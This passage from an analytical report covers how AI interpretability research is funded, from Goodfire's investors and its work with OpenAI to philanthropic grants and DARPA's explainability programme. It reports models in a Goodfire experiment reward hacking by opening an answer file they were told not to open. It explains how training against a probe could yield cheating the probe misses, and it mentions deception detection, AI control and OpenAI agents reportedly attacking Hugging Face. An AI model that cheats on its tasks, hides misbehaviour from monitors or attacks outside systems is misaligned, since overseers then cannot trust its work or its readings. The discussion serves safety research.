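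Biology might provide harder problems. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) names Prima Mente, a healthcare start-up, as one of Goodfire's first customers. Prima Mente had built a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments. Goodfire's researchers examined the model and concluded that it relied mainly on fragment length, which the existing literature had not identified as diagnostically significant. Goodfire (2026) calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that can serve many purposes.

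This is a good example of the method's value, because a researcher who only had the model's diagnoses would not have learned what it was using. But the claim that the finding is major comes from the company. Knowing what a model relies on gives doctors a hypothesis about the disease, which they still need to test on patients.

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, its post about the Series B, also names the Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners. Arc's co-founder Patrick Hsu has said that Goodfire's tools helped his institute extract new biological concepts from Evo 2, its DNA model. However, a "partner" may be an organization that pays a large annual fee or one that provides a model and some data in exchange for free help.

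On the assumed costs above, Goodfire would need $60 million a year in revenue to support itself. That is 600 customers paying $100,000 each, or six large AI developers paying $10 million each. The second sounds more realistic, but large developers are also the most able to do the work themselves. Anthropic, for example, already uses its own probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user.

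### OpenAI's interest

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches. According to IT之家's summary of the story, a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. There was no deal. Goodfire's management thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

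At $5 billion, a 12% stake would have been worth $600 million, four times what the Series B investors had paid less than a year earlier. Start-ups rarely pass up such a chance. However, the story relies on unnamed sources, and an executive's suggestion falls short of a formal offer.

Goodfire's reported reason for staying independent makes commercial sense. It needs access to its customers' most valuable secrets, and Google or Anthropic would be unlikely to give that access to an OpenAI subsidiary. Independence is also better for the research, because if OpenAI had bought Goodfire, the team would have been as vulnerable to a change of priorities as OpenAI's Superalignment team was.

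According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's essay defending neurons, which several leading researchers thought was oversold. The essay wasn't about a product, and a strict commercial manager might never have paid for it. Basic research can therefore raise a start-up's value even when no customer buys the result. But this rewards research that impresses a chief executive, and other researchers may judge the same work quite differently.

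Instead, the two companies agreed in November to place Goodfire's researchers inside OpenAI. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although some will be published. Zvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If so, it is the best evidence yet that a leading developer values what Goodfire does. It is unclear whether OpenAI is paying, or how much.

This demand may not last either. OpenAI was under heavy pressure after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed in September. The accord is voluntary. A law requiring developers to have outsiders examine their models' internals would give Goodfire a much more dependable market.

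Being both a supplier and an assessor creates a conflict of interest. Goodfire has a reason to keep OpenAI happy, and it discussed selling itself to OpenAI only months before. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods, which should help. The conflict matters less for debugging, where OpenAI wants to hear about problems, than it would for a public verdict on a model's safety.

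### The dispute over intentional design

Goodfire's most controversial product idea is "intentional design", which means using interpretability to control what a model learns during training. McGrath made the case for it in a February 2026 essay for Goodfire. He argued that developers currently have a poor view of what a model is learning and only imprecise, infrequent control over it. They choose some data, train the model, see what went wrong and try again. McGrath thinks they could do much better if they could see what the model was learning and correct it as they went.

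One version uses a probe as part of the reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and an automatic procedure strengthens whatever earned a high score. If the score depends only on the final answer, the model may learn to cheat. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a Goodfire experiment from November 2026 in which researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, but told them not to open the file. With ordinary rewards, the models learned to look in the file almost every time. The researchers then used a probe to penalise signs of cheating in the models' activations, and Goodfire says this sharply reduced the cheating.

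A simplified version of the reward shows both the attraction and the danger:

- reward: R = T − βp

Here T is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the model is cheating, and β sets the size of the penalty. If honest work solves 60% of the puzzles and cheating solves all of them, then without a penalty cheating earns 1 on average and honest work earns 0.6. If β is 0.5 and the probe gives 0.9 for cheating and 0 for honest work, cheating earns only 0.55 while honest work still earns 0.6, so the model does better by being honest.

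But the model might find a way of cheating that the probe scores at only 0.1. This would earn 0.95, more than either honesty or obvious cheating, so training would strengthen it. The developer would then have a model that cheats and a probe that mostly fails to detect it. Researchers call this obfuscated reward hacking.

Critics worry about this partly because they want to keep interpretability as an independent check. When a probe finds no problem, that is decent evidence only if training did not reward the model for fooling the probe, so they see some value in the slow cycle of guessing and checking that McGrath wants to replace.

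Guessing and checking isn't perfectly safe either. A developer who trains five versions of a model and releases the one with the cleanest probe readings is also selecting for models that look good on the probe. But that is one choice among five, whereas reinforcement learning can make thousands of small adjustments, each of which may push the model towards whatever the probe misses.

Goodfire's reply relies on an earlier experiment in which the company used a probe to halve a language model's hallucinations, or confident false statements. *Don't Fight Backprop*, Web Directions' summary of a podcast interview with Balsam and McGrath, describes the experiment as a proof of concept that used a frozen probe, which doesn't change as the model trains, and did not cause obfuscated reward hacking.

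Freezing the probe wouldn't be enough on its own, since the model could still change the activations the probe reads. It would be safer to have the probe read the activations of an untouched copy of the original model as it processes the new model's answers. The new model could then fool the probe only through what it writes. Developers could also keep some probes out of training and use them only for testing, although two probes trained on similar examples may miss the same things.

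Hallucinations are a relatively easy case because researchers can check a model's answers against the facts. This would have shown them if the model had learned to make false statements that the probe missed. They can't do this with a model that is hiding its goals, which is where an independent check would be most valuable. Researchers have also tested the new technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the signals easier to read. But a larger model might also be better at evading a probe.

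Goodfire's experiments are reasonable evidence against the claim that training with probes always backfires. They don't yet justify training a powerful model this way to prevent deception, at least not without other checks that aren't used in training.

A less risky form of intentional design changes the training data. In September 2026 Ai2, a non-profit institute that releases its models along with their training data, described how Goodfire had used its materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test fixes. Removing a bad example doesn't directly reward the model for producing clean activations, so it puts less pressure on the model to hide unwanted behaviour.

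The business model creates an incentive to pursue the riskier version, because developers will usually pay more for a better model than for an audit that might find problems. Goodfire's Series B post presents intentional design as the first of the company's two main activities. McGrath promised to develop it responsibly, and there is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but it would be expensive for his company to conclude that the critics were right.

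### What happened to the research

Goodfire has kept publishing. It posted at least six pieces of research between 7 May and 11 June 2026. Judging by their titles, about half were basic science, such as a study of why larger models learn more, and the rest were closer to tools. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), a September paper on detecting cheating with probes, has 18 authors, and few university groups could put that many people on one interpretability paper.

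It also publishes selectively, as Balsam and McGrath discussed in their interview. This is normal for a company whose research is also its product, but the company may have the most reason to withhold its most valuable methods.

Goodfire's methods have changed a lot. In 2025 it promoted its researchers' pioneering work on sparse autoencoders. By March 2026, according to the original page for The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, it had shifted towards studying geometric structure in a model's activations. It has also worked on a way to find which parts of a model matter by removing them one at a time. Most of the field was becoming less enthusiastic about autoencoders, so Goodfire had good scientific reasons to move on. Its investors probably didn't mind, since they had bought shares in the company and weren't attached to a particular method.

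The change in Goodfire's stated mission is more worrying for anyone who mainly wants explanations. In 2024 it described itself as dedicated to "advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems" and mentioned reducing catastrophic risks. By 2026 it described its mission as building "the next generation of safe and powerful AI" through understanding, which makes understanding a means to that end. This needn't harm the research, but a company short of money is likely to protect the work that helps it build AI.

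For now, Goodfire has enough money for both basic research and customer work. It committed to continuing basic research in its Series B post, and Cammarata's months of work on neurons suggest that the commitment is sincere. But it won't be properly tested until the company has a year of cash left and has to choose between a slow research project and a customer's deadline.

### Starting smaller

Leap Laboratories, another interpretability start-up, began with a grant and planned to fund its research by selling products. A grant doesn't give the funder shares, so nobody needs the company to become very large. A start-up with ten staff and costs of $2 million a year could break even with 20 customers paying $100,000 each, while Goodfire would need 600 on the assumptions above.

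A company like that could spend ten years on a difficult question if its customers stayed, without having to persuade new investors every two years. But its whole budget would be a tenth of the $20 million a year that Goodfire is assumed to spend on computing, so it would mostly have to study small models. Until its first customers arrived, it would also depend on its grant as much as any non-profit does.

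## What have philanthropic grants paid for, and for how long?

Philanthropic grants for interpretability usually last one or two years. They have paid for salaries, doctoral students and computing at universities and non-profits, and occasionally for independent researchers. Some researchers have stayed funded for four years or more, but mostly by winning several grants in a row, without knowing at the start whether they would get the later ones.

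Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is probably the largest of these funders. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The other funders have some backers in common. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, finances Schmidt Sciences, backed a grants programme at OpenAI and invested in Goodfire.

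### What the funders offered

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy asked for proposals on AI alignment, with interpretability as one of four topics. Beckstead and Bergal, who ran the call, offered grants of up to $1 million over up to two years. Anyone could apply, including people in industry and people with no employer. Grantees had to send a three-page report every six months and a final one. The grants were not renewable, but Open Philanthropy might invite the best grantees to apply for larger and longer grants.

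Open Philanthropy eventually gave $15.7 million through this call. It names 23 recipients, five of them for interpretability: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli and Roger Grosse, all at universities. It doesn't publish individual amounts, but if these 23 were the only recipients and got equal grants, about $3.4 million would have gone to interpretability. An earlier version of its page, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, also listed Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang, apparently under interpretability, with no institution beside their names, which suggests that the call did fund individuals, as it had offered to.

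Open Philanthropy's next big call, *Request for Proposals* (2025), was much larger, with plans to spend roughly $40 million in five months across 21 research areas. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, and applicants could ask for anything from computing credits to the money to start a new institute. Applicants, who could be graduate students, began by sending a 300-word expression of interest. Typical projects would last between six months and two years. Open Philanthropy had raised the usual maximum award fivefold but kept the same two-year maximum for a typical project.

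The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes smaller grants, many of them to individuals. In April 2023 it gave Jessica Rumbelow $195,000, meant to last a year, to start an organisation that would automate interpretability methods. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a newer fund with the same grantmaking team, reports on its page *Jessica Rumbelow* that she launched Leap Laboratories. Open Philanthropy added $230,000 for the company's research, mainly because an outside technical adviser recommended it, according to Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs*. This seems a sensible use of small grants, because a year of seed money is enough to find out whether anyone else will pay, even though it is too short to answer a hard scientific question.

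Some grants are made without an open call. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, recommended $110,000 for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard after discussing their plans with them and asking other researchers about their work. According to Giving What We Can, a charity that promotes effective giving, most of the money would help them set up a computing cluster and hire graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. They hoped to eventually build a dashboard that shows what an AI system believes about its user and about itself. The grant has no published end date.

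OpenAI ran the fastest programme, telling applicants they would hear back within four weeks of the deadline. Its *Superalignment Fast Grants*, announced in December 2023 in partnership with Schmidt, offered $10 million in total. Academic labs, non-profits and individuals could get between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students could win a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. Grants lasted one to two years, according to Grantable's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a copy of the announcement on a site for grant seekers.

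One of these grants went to Oxford, mainly to support Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student working on mechanistic interpretability. An Oxford doctorate usually takes three or four years, so he would probably need other money to finish. Oxford's Department of Engineering Science (2024), in *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research*, put the grant programme's acceptance rate below 2%. It published this news in November 2024, six months after OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team, which created the grants. The grants continued after that, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have held a second round.

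When a programme accepts few applications, the field loses a lot of research time to applying. If the average Fast Grant was $200,000, there were 50 grants and more than 2,500 applications. At 20 hours per application, researchers spent at least 25 person-years applying for grants that could fund about 67 person-years of work at $150,000 each. OpenAI kept its form simple, so 20 hours may be too high, but even five hours per application adds up to more than six person-years.

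Schmidt Sciences offered the longest terms of the open calls. Its 2026 interpretability programme invited individuals, universities, national laboratories and non-profits anywhere in the world to propose projects of one to three years with budgets of $300,000 to $1 million. Length and budget were independent, so applicants could request the full $1 million for a one-year project. Schmidt Sciences also offered grantees the use of its own computing resources. Grantees write interim and final reports and meet programme officers, though Schmidt Sciences says these meetings are not evaluative. Its parallel call on trustworthy AI had a second tier of $1 million to $5 million but the same three-year limit.

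| Funder | Size of award | Length | Who could get it | Published reporting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Up to $1 million | Up to 2 years | Anyone | Three pages every 6 months, and a final report |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Usually $50,000 to $5 million | 6 months to 2 years for a typical project | Researchers, students, labs, existing and new organisations | None in the call |
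| Long-Term Future Fund, 2023 | $195,000 | 1 year | Jessica Rumbelow | None for this grant |
| Longtermism Fund, on Longview's advice | $110,000 | Not published | Wattenberg and Viégas | None for this grant |
| OpenAI Fast Grants, 2023 | $100,000 to $2 million | 1 to 2 years | Academic labs, non-profits, individuals | None in the announcement |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | $300,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 years | Individuals, universities, national laboratories, non-profits | Interim and final reports, with meetings |

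These grants pay for less research than their totals suggest. If a university lab wins $1 million from Schmidt Sciences and spreads it over three years, indirect costs such as buildings and administration can take up to 10%. If that means 10% of the direct costs, about $909,000 is left for research, or $303,000 a year, which might pay for two postdoctoral researchers and some travel. The minimum award of $300,000 over three years wouldn't cover one postdoctoral researcher.

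Open Philanthropy also capped overhead at 10% in 2025. American universities often charge the federal government more than 50%, and at 50% a $1 million grant would leave only about $667,000 for research. The cap helps the researcher, but the university has to cover the rest of its overhead from other sources. For universities that waive overhead on donations, Open Philanthropy offered to treat the grant as a gift.

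### Stringing grants together

Successive grants have supported David Bau, a professor at Northeastern University, since 2022 and should last into 2026. He was among the recipients in April 2022. That November, Open Philanthropy awarded him another $562,128 over two years to study large language models, followed by $1,095,017 over two more years (Open Philanthropy, 2024). The latest grant is nearly twice the size of the one before. This is roughly what Beckstead and Bergal had said might happen to grantees who did outstanding work.

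Gaps between grants were less risky for Bau because he already had a university post. If a renewal had failed, he would have lost students and computing, but presumably not his own salary. A non-profit researcher in the same situation could lose their salary as well.

Wattenberg and Viégas also had more than one funder. Open Philanthropy gave Harvard $1 million over two years for their work on whether language models have developed internal models of their users and of themselves. This work is close to the dashboard idea in the Longview grant, but Open Philanthropy's grant was about nine times as large.

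The longest interpretability grant these funders have published seems to be to EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds and studies open models. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,642,273 over four years for research led by Nora Belrose, who would hire other researchers. Four years is long enough for a new hire to try a second project if the first one fails.

| Recipient | Amount | Length | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
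| EleutherAI | $2,642,273 | 4 years | $661,000 |
| Northeastern (Bau), 2024 | $1,095,017 | 2 years | $548,000 |
| Harvard (Wattenberg and Viégas) | $1,000,000 | 2 years | $500,000 |
| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | $737,000 | 2 years | $369,000 |
| Northeastern (Bau), November 2022 | $562,128 | 2 years | $281,000 |
| Jessica Rumbelow | $195,000 | 1 year | $195,000 |

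In September 2024, Good Ventures awarded a grant to the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, a small non-profit led by Atticus Geiger, for research, open course materials and a mentorship programme (Good Ventures, *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*). Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation and often funds what Open Philanthropy recommends.

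Grants to individuals are smaller still. Open Philanthropy gave Neel Nanda $70,000 for independent interpretability research. He later joined Google DeepMind, and MacDiarmid joined Anthropic. A philanthropist could see this as a success, because a small grant supported a researcher until a much richer employer took over the funding. But grants have also partly paid to train people for companies, whose priorities philanthropists can't control.

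### The renewal arithmetic

This report assumes that a researcher must apply for her next grant six months before her current money ends. None of the funders sets this rule, but it fits their timetables. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy aimed to answer expressions of interest within two weeks, recommended that invited applicants send a full proposal within six weeks, and aimed to decide within about two months of receiving it. Those steps add up to roughly four months, before any legal checks. The researcher also needs time to warn her staff if their jobs are ending.

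The results she can show are then:

- months of results = length of grant in months − 6

Six months before the grant ends, a one-year grantee has six months of results to show and a three-year grantee has 30, which is five times as much from a grant three times as long. If each spends the first three months hiring people and setting up computers, the figures fall to three months and 27, a ratio of nine to one.

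Renewals also multiply the chances of failure. Chris Olah's programme had lasted about 12 years by 2025. Suppose a grantee wants to last as long, and each renewal succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others:

| Length of each grant | Months of results when applying | Renewals needed in 12 years | Chance of lasting 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 11 | 9% |
| 2 years | 18 | 5 | 33% |
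| 3 years | 30 | 3 | 51% |
| 4 years | 42 | 2 | 64% |

The 80% is invented, and real renewals aren't independent. A funder who has renewed a researcher twice probably trusts her, as Open Philanthropy seems to trust Bau. A researcher can also apply to several funders. If two funders each have a 55% chance of accepting her, and decide independently, her chance of getting at least one grant is again about 80%. The second application helps less if the funders share advisers or have similar views about what is promising.

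Researchers may also have to reapply at a bad time. Somebody who took a two-year grant in April 2022 to work on polysemantic neurons would have applied again in October 2023, the month Anthropic published its first major results with sparse autoencoders. She might have had 18 months of good work to show, using methods that reviewers suddenly considered out of date. On a one-year grant, she would have applied in October 2022, a month after *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, and probably too soon to have done much with it.

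A sensible one-year grantee will therefore choose a project that can produce something presentable in three to six months, even if her funder sincerely asks for ambitious work. Funders could weaken this incentive by basing renewals on how good the grantee's judgement has been so far, or by deciding on renewals a year early. Beckstead and Bergal's light reporting requirements helped a little, since a grantee could admit in a three-page report that nothing had worked yet, but they wouldn't help her much when she asked for more money.

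Short grants let a funder move its money when the evidence changes. A funder that promised five years of support for autoencoder research in early 2024 might have regretted it by the spring of 2025. But a funder could support a researcher for five years without tying her to one method.

### How a call steers research

A call for proposals influences more research than it funds. Fewer than one in 50 applicants for the Fast Grants succeeded, but every applicant had to think of a project that OpenAI might like, and some of those rejected presumably went ahead with other money. The wording of a call matters most to researchers without a settled agenda, including many students and newcomers in interpretability.

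Open Philanthropy asked for quite different things in its two calls. Chris Olah, by then at Anthropic, wrote the interpretability section of the 2021 call. In that section, *Interpretability*, Olah (2021) asked for methods with a plausible path to a full mechanistic understanding of neural networks. He preferred a rigorous account of one small part of a model to a looser account of the whole, and wanted methods that could discover mechanisms nobody had predicted. The methods also had to scale with enough human effort, which ruled out any method where the work required grew exponentially with model size.

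Olah's "aspirational goal" was to fully reverse-engineer any modern network, and he suggested three ways to tell whether someone had done it. The first is a form of induction, which assumes that the explanation of every neuron in one layer is correct and shows that the next layer's weights then produce the features claimed for it. The second is a theory that accounts for every parameter. In the image model InceptionV1, for example, the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector must be positive only at the bottom, because that is where cars have wheels. The third and hardest is to write a working copy of the network by hand without looking at the original. Researchers had roughly managed all three for the small circuits that detect curves. Olah estimated that about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1 as a whole had been reverse-engineered.

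None of this required grantees to beat simpler methods at a practical task. A careful study of a new circuit would have been a good project, and Olah recommended such studies to beginners because they were very likely to find something.

In 2025 Open Philanthropy put a star beside its favourite topics and a dagger beside those for which it would set a high bar. It advised anyone choosing between several topics to avoid the daggers. Seven of the 21 topics came under the heading of model transparency:

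- Starred: applications of white-box techniques, meaning methods that use a model's internals
- Unmarked: activation monitoring, finding features, toy models, reasoning in plain language, and interpretability benchmarks
- Daggered: designing more transparent models

Applicants for the starred topic had to compare their method with the strongest available method that does not use the model's internals. In its longer guide to the topics, Open Philanthropy (2025) illustrated the need for this with the example of researchers who used autoencoder features to reduce a model's bias and found that this worked no better than rewording the prompt. Open Philanthropy also welcomed studies of why existing methods fail.

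Open Philanthropy published its call in February 2025, ten months before Google DeepMind's team announced its turn to pragmatic interpretability and almost two years before Anthropic's similar announcement. It therefore turned to shorter-term work on its own, before the companies did, apparently because it had read the same disappointing results.

The funder was still open to basic research. Five of the seven topics had no mark, and some of those were quite fundamental. For work on finding features, the funder's guide stated a preference for substantially new ideas over small changes that improve an autoencoder's score. This is good protection against grantees pursuing higher scores to support their next application. A researcher who wanted to reverse-engineer a tiny network completely could still apply if the result would teach people something about larger ones, though she would have known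 that the funder was more interested in other work.

The dagger is a less precise indication of a topic's merit, because it can also reflect the funder's possible lack of expertise. The guide sets a high bar for work on more transparent models because the topic had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and because Open Philanthropy might not be able to tell useful proposals from the rest. Open Philanthropy described the whole list as biased towards areas its evaluators knew.

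Open Philanthropy had been more willing to fund the idea before. In March 2023, it gave the non-profit FAR.AI $100,000 for a project led by Alex Tamkin to develop a more interpretable kind of network, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. The 2025 guide cites Tamkin's work as an example to build on, under the topic marked with a dagger. Later in 2025, Leo Gao's group got one of the few encouraging results in ambitious interpretability by training models to have simple circuits. A newcomer seeking Open Philanthropy funding to follow up that result would have started at a disadvantage.

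Schmidt Sciences set an even narrower scope for its 2026 call. It sought research on whether interpretability could detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer their reasoning to remove it. It excluded work on autoencoder training that didn't measure the effect on monitoring or steering. It also excluded work on predicting how models generalise, general-purpose auditing and using models for scientific discovery, unless that work explicitly assessed the effect on deception.

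A proposal only to repeat Nick Cammarata's audit of neurons on another model would be ineligible. An academic could instead propose to find neurons that are active when a model lies, use them to detect lies, and compare the result with a method that reads only the model's answers. The audit would then be a first step. Perhaps half of her budget would go to test cases and baselines, and she would learn less about the other neurons, but she would find out whether her labels were useful, which Cammarata's critics want to know.

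Schmidt Sciences defines deception as a contradiction between what a model says and what it internally represents as true. This definition is hard to apply because a researcher must know what the model represents to tell whether a case is deceptive, which is what her method is supposed to discover. She can avoid this problem by training a model to lie about facts it demonstrably knows, but a method that works on these planted lies may miss natural ones.

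Schmidt Sciences has planned a contest that might help. According to its *AI Interpretability*, red teams and blue teams from universities and non-profits will compete over how to detect deceptive reasoning, and the blue teams won't know in advance what behaviour to look for. A probe trained on one familiar kind of lie would therefore be less likely to succeed. The contest would also give researchers an answer that somebody else can check, which they usually lack.

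The narrow focus may be reasonable for a pilot. Schmidt Sciences said that signs of progress could lead to a significantly larger investment, and a small programme is more likely to show progress if everyone works on the same problem. It planned to announce its decisions in the summer of 2026 but doesn't seem to have published a list of recipients. Three-year projects that began that autumn would end in late 2029, so if Schmidt Sciences decides on the larger investment before then, it will have to judge from partial results.

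### The FTX Future Fund

Grantees can lose promised money through no fault of their own. The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. Beckstead, who had helped run Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, led the fund. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its promised grants.

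Anthropic had already received Bankman-Fried's money for the shares it sold him, but many of the fund's grantees had only been promised grants. FTX's administrators also asked recipients to return donations, and some did, so a careful non-profit might have hesitated to spend even the money it had received.

If a group spends $2 million a year, gets half of that from the Future Fund, and has $1 million in reserve, the fund's collapse leaves it $1 million short each year. The reserve lets it keep everyone for 12 months while it looks for another donor. Without a reserve, it has to dismiss about half its staff immediately. Many small research groups have little in reserve, partly because project grants rarely include money to save.

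The other funders couldn't easily fill the gap. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its long-term programmes, including AI, while it worked out a higher bar for grants. Moskovitz's fortune had shrunk because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had lost more than half their value that year. Two funders that looked independent got into difficulty together because both depended on the price of technology assets, so applying to both protected researchers less than it seemed to.

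It is unclear how much of the lost money was meant for interpretability. The field did not stop, and Open Philanthropy made its second award to Bau in the same month. The loss probably hurt newcomers and people hoping to start organisations most, because they had no record with the surviving funders.

### How the non-profit groups fared

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who met online to build an open alternative to OpenAI's language models. It became a non-profit in 2023, with early support from technology companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face. Open Philanthropy then gave it a grant that provided a separate source of income for its interpretability work. The grant was worth $661,000 a year, enough to pay for perhaps four researchers and their computing.

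Besides publishing its own interpretability papers, EleutherAI released the Pythia models, a family of small language models with copies saved throughout training so that outsiders could study how mechanisms form. In its 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy asks anyone designing a more transparent model to match the smallest Pythia model. EleutherAI also provided computing for a 2023 paper by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, one of the first to apply sparse autoencoders to language models. In May 2026 EleutherAI's website still listed interpretability as one of its research areas, but didn't show how many people work on it.

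Redwood Research started in 2021 and relied mainly on general support from Open Philanthropy. Its researchers led the 2022 work on name completion that Gao later used for comparison. They also developed causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by replacing the activations that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, then checking whether the model still performs about as well. From 2023 Redwood moved towards AI control, which is research on limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its developers.

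Redwood's leaders seem to have left interpretability because they decided that something else was more promising. There is no sign that they left because Redwood ran out of money. Its interpretability work lasted about two years, the length of a typical grant, but general support allowed it to continue or to change subject. By 2025 Open Philanthropy agreed with Redwood's leaders to some extent, since it gave control evaluations a star.

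Apollo Research began in 2023, six months after FTX's collapse, with grants from Open Philanthropy and other donors. It had one programme on interpretability and another on testing models for deception. The interpretability team worked on dividing a model's parameters into meaningful parts, an alternative to dividing its activations with an autoencoder. In 2025 several of the team's members moved to Goodfire, while Apollo concentrated on its tests. This was another programme that lasted about two years at its original employer, but the research continued at Goodfire with investors' money.

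AI developers immediately wanted Apollo's tests because they could use the results before releasing a model. They had no similar use for a method for decomposing parameters. An organisation that does both kinds of work will probably find it easier to expand the tests, even if its donors never ask it to choose. Donors can prevent this only by restricting some of their money to the slower work, as Open Philanthropy did at EleutherAI. Such a restriction keeps the money on the topic, but a similar one would have kept Redwood working on interpretability after its researchers had lost confidence in it.

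FAR.AI, founded in 2022, has kept up a small interpretability programme alongside its research on how to attack and defend AI systems. Grants and donations pay for most of its work. Besides the $100,000 for Tamkin's project, Open Philanthropy gave it $50,000 for interpretability research with him. Those sums would pay for one or two people for a year. FAR.AI later studied how a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, plans its moves. It could afford this sort of project partly because its other programmes supported the organisation, and a lull in interpretability grants wouldn't close it.

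Transluce is the youngest of the five. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from MIT, launched it in October 2024 with philanthropic money. It first released descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's neurons and the system that had written them. This was a good first project for a new non-profit because it was finished, free and immediately useful. Transluce has since also built tools for examining how AI agents behave, including some that read an agent's transcripts without looking inside the model. Its interpretability work has lasted a little over two years, and the neuron descriptions will stay useful as long as anyone studies that version of Llama.

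## What have governments and universities sustained?

The US military was funding a research programme on explaining AI four years before Open Philanthropy's first call for alignment proposals. The programme ended on schedule in 2021. The next comparable American programme doesn't seem to have announced any awards by late November 2026. Some university researchers have spent much longer on the problem of explaining AI, mostly by moving from one sponsor to the next.

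### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military. It planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015, and the research ran for four years from 2017, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). In a 2017 progress update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the programme's manager, David Gunning, listed questions a user might ask an AI system, such as why it made a choice, when to trust it and how to correct an error.

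An official figure for the cost is hard to find, but press reports at the time put it at around $70 million, or $17.5 million a year. Eleven teams built systems that could explain their decisions, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The first phase lasted 18 months and the second 30. Teams worked on problems in which an analyst used AI to sift through data such as images or video, and on problems in which a person supervised an autonomous machine.

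In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the program's aim as AI systems that users can understand and appropriately trust. More trust doesn't help when the system is wrong. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 cases right, so a user who always follows it also gets 80 right. If explanations help her catch 10 of the 20 errors but also lead her to reject four correct answers, she gets 86 right. If they lead her to reject 12 correct answers, she gets 78 right, which is worse than always following the system.

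DARPA therefore required the teams to test their explanations on people. In a typical study, some participants used an AI system with explanations and others used it without them. The researchers compared how well each group did the task and predicted the system's behaviour. About 12,700 people took part across the programme. A researcher guided roughly 1,900 of them, and the rest worked through the experiment alone, often online.

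In their retrospective, the managers reported that participants preferred systems that came with explanations, but that explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. A complicated explanation could make performance worse by giving participants too much to think about. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases. The managers also concluded that no single method of explanation suits every user and task.

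The number of participants makes these findings more credible than most results in this field, but they are more useful for understanding people than networks. A heatmap that highlights the important parts of an image may help an analyst spot a mistake even if it misrepresents how the network reached its answer. User studies measure whether explanations help users, so a team could succeed in the programme without finding any mechanism.

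DARPA programmes are usually designed to end after a few years, and the agency expects companies or other parts of government to adopt whatever worked. Near the end of its explainability programme, DARPA paid the software company Kitware to collect the teams' code into an open toolkit, and Kitware kept developing the part that makes heatmaps. There was no second explainability programme to apply to, so the teams had to find other sponsors or change subject just as work on the largest language models was beginning.

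### Nine years of David Bau's research

Some of the research looked inside networks. Class Central's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence* outlines a 2019 keynote on the programme and includes network dissection, a method that David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced in 2017. Bau was then a doctoral student, after a career building products at Microsoft and Google.

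Network dissection labels the neurons in an image model automatically. It requires a collection of pictures in which people have outlined each object, part and texture. The researcher finds the areas of each picture where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%, and compares them with the outlines for each concept:

- overlap: IoU = |A ∩ L| / |A ∪ L|

A is the set of pixels where the neuron is highly active, and L is the set of pixels that people labelled with the concept. If a neuron is highly active on 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 500 are in both sets, the overlap is 500 divided by the 2,000 pixels in at least one set, or 0.25. Bau and Zhou's group counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded the low threshold of 0.04.

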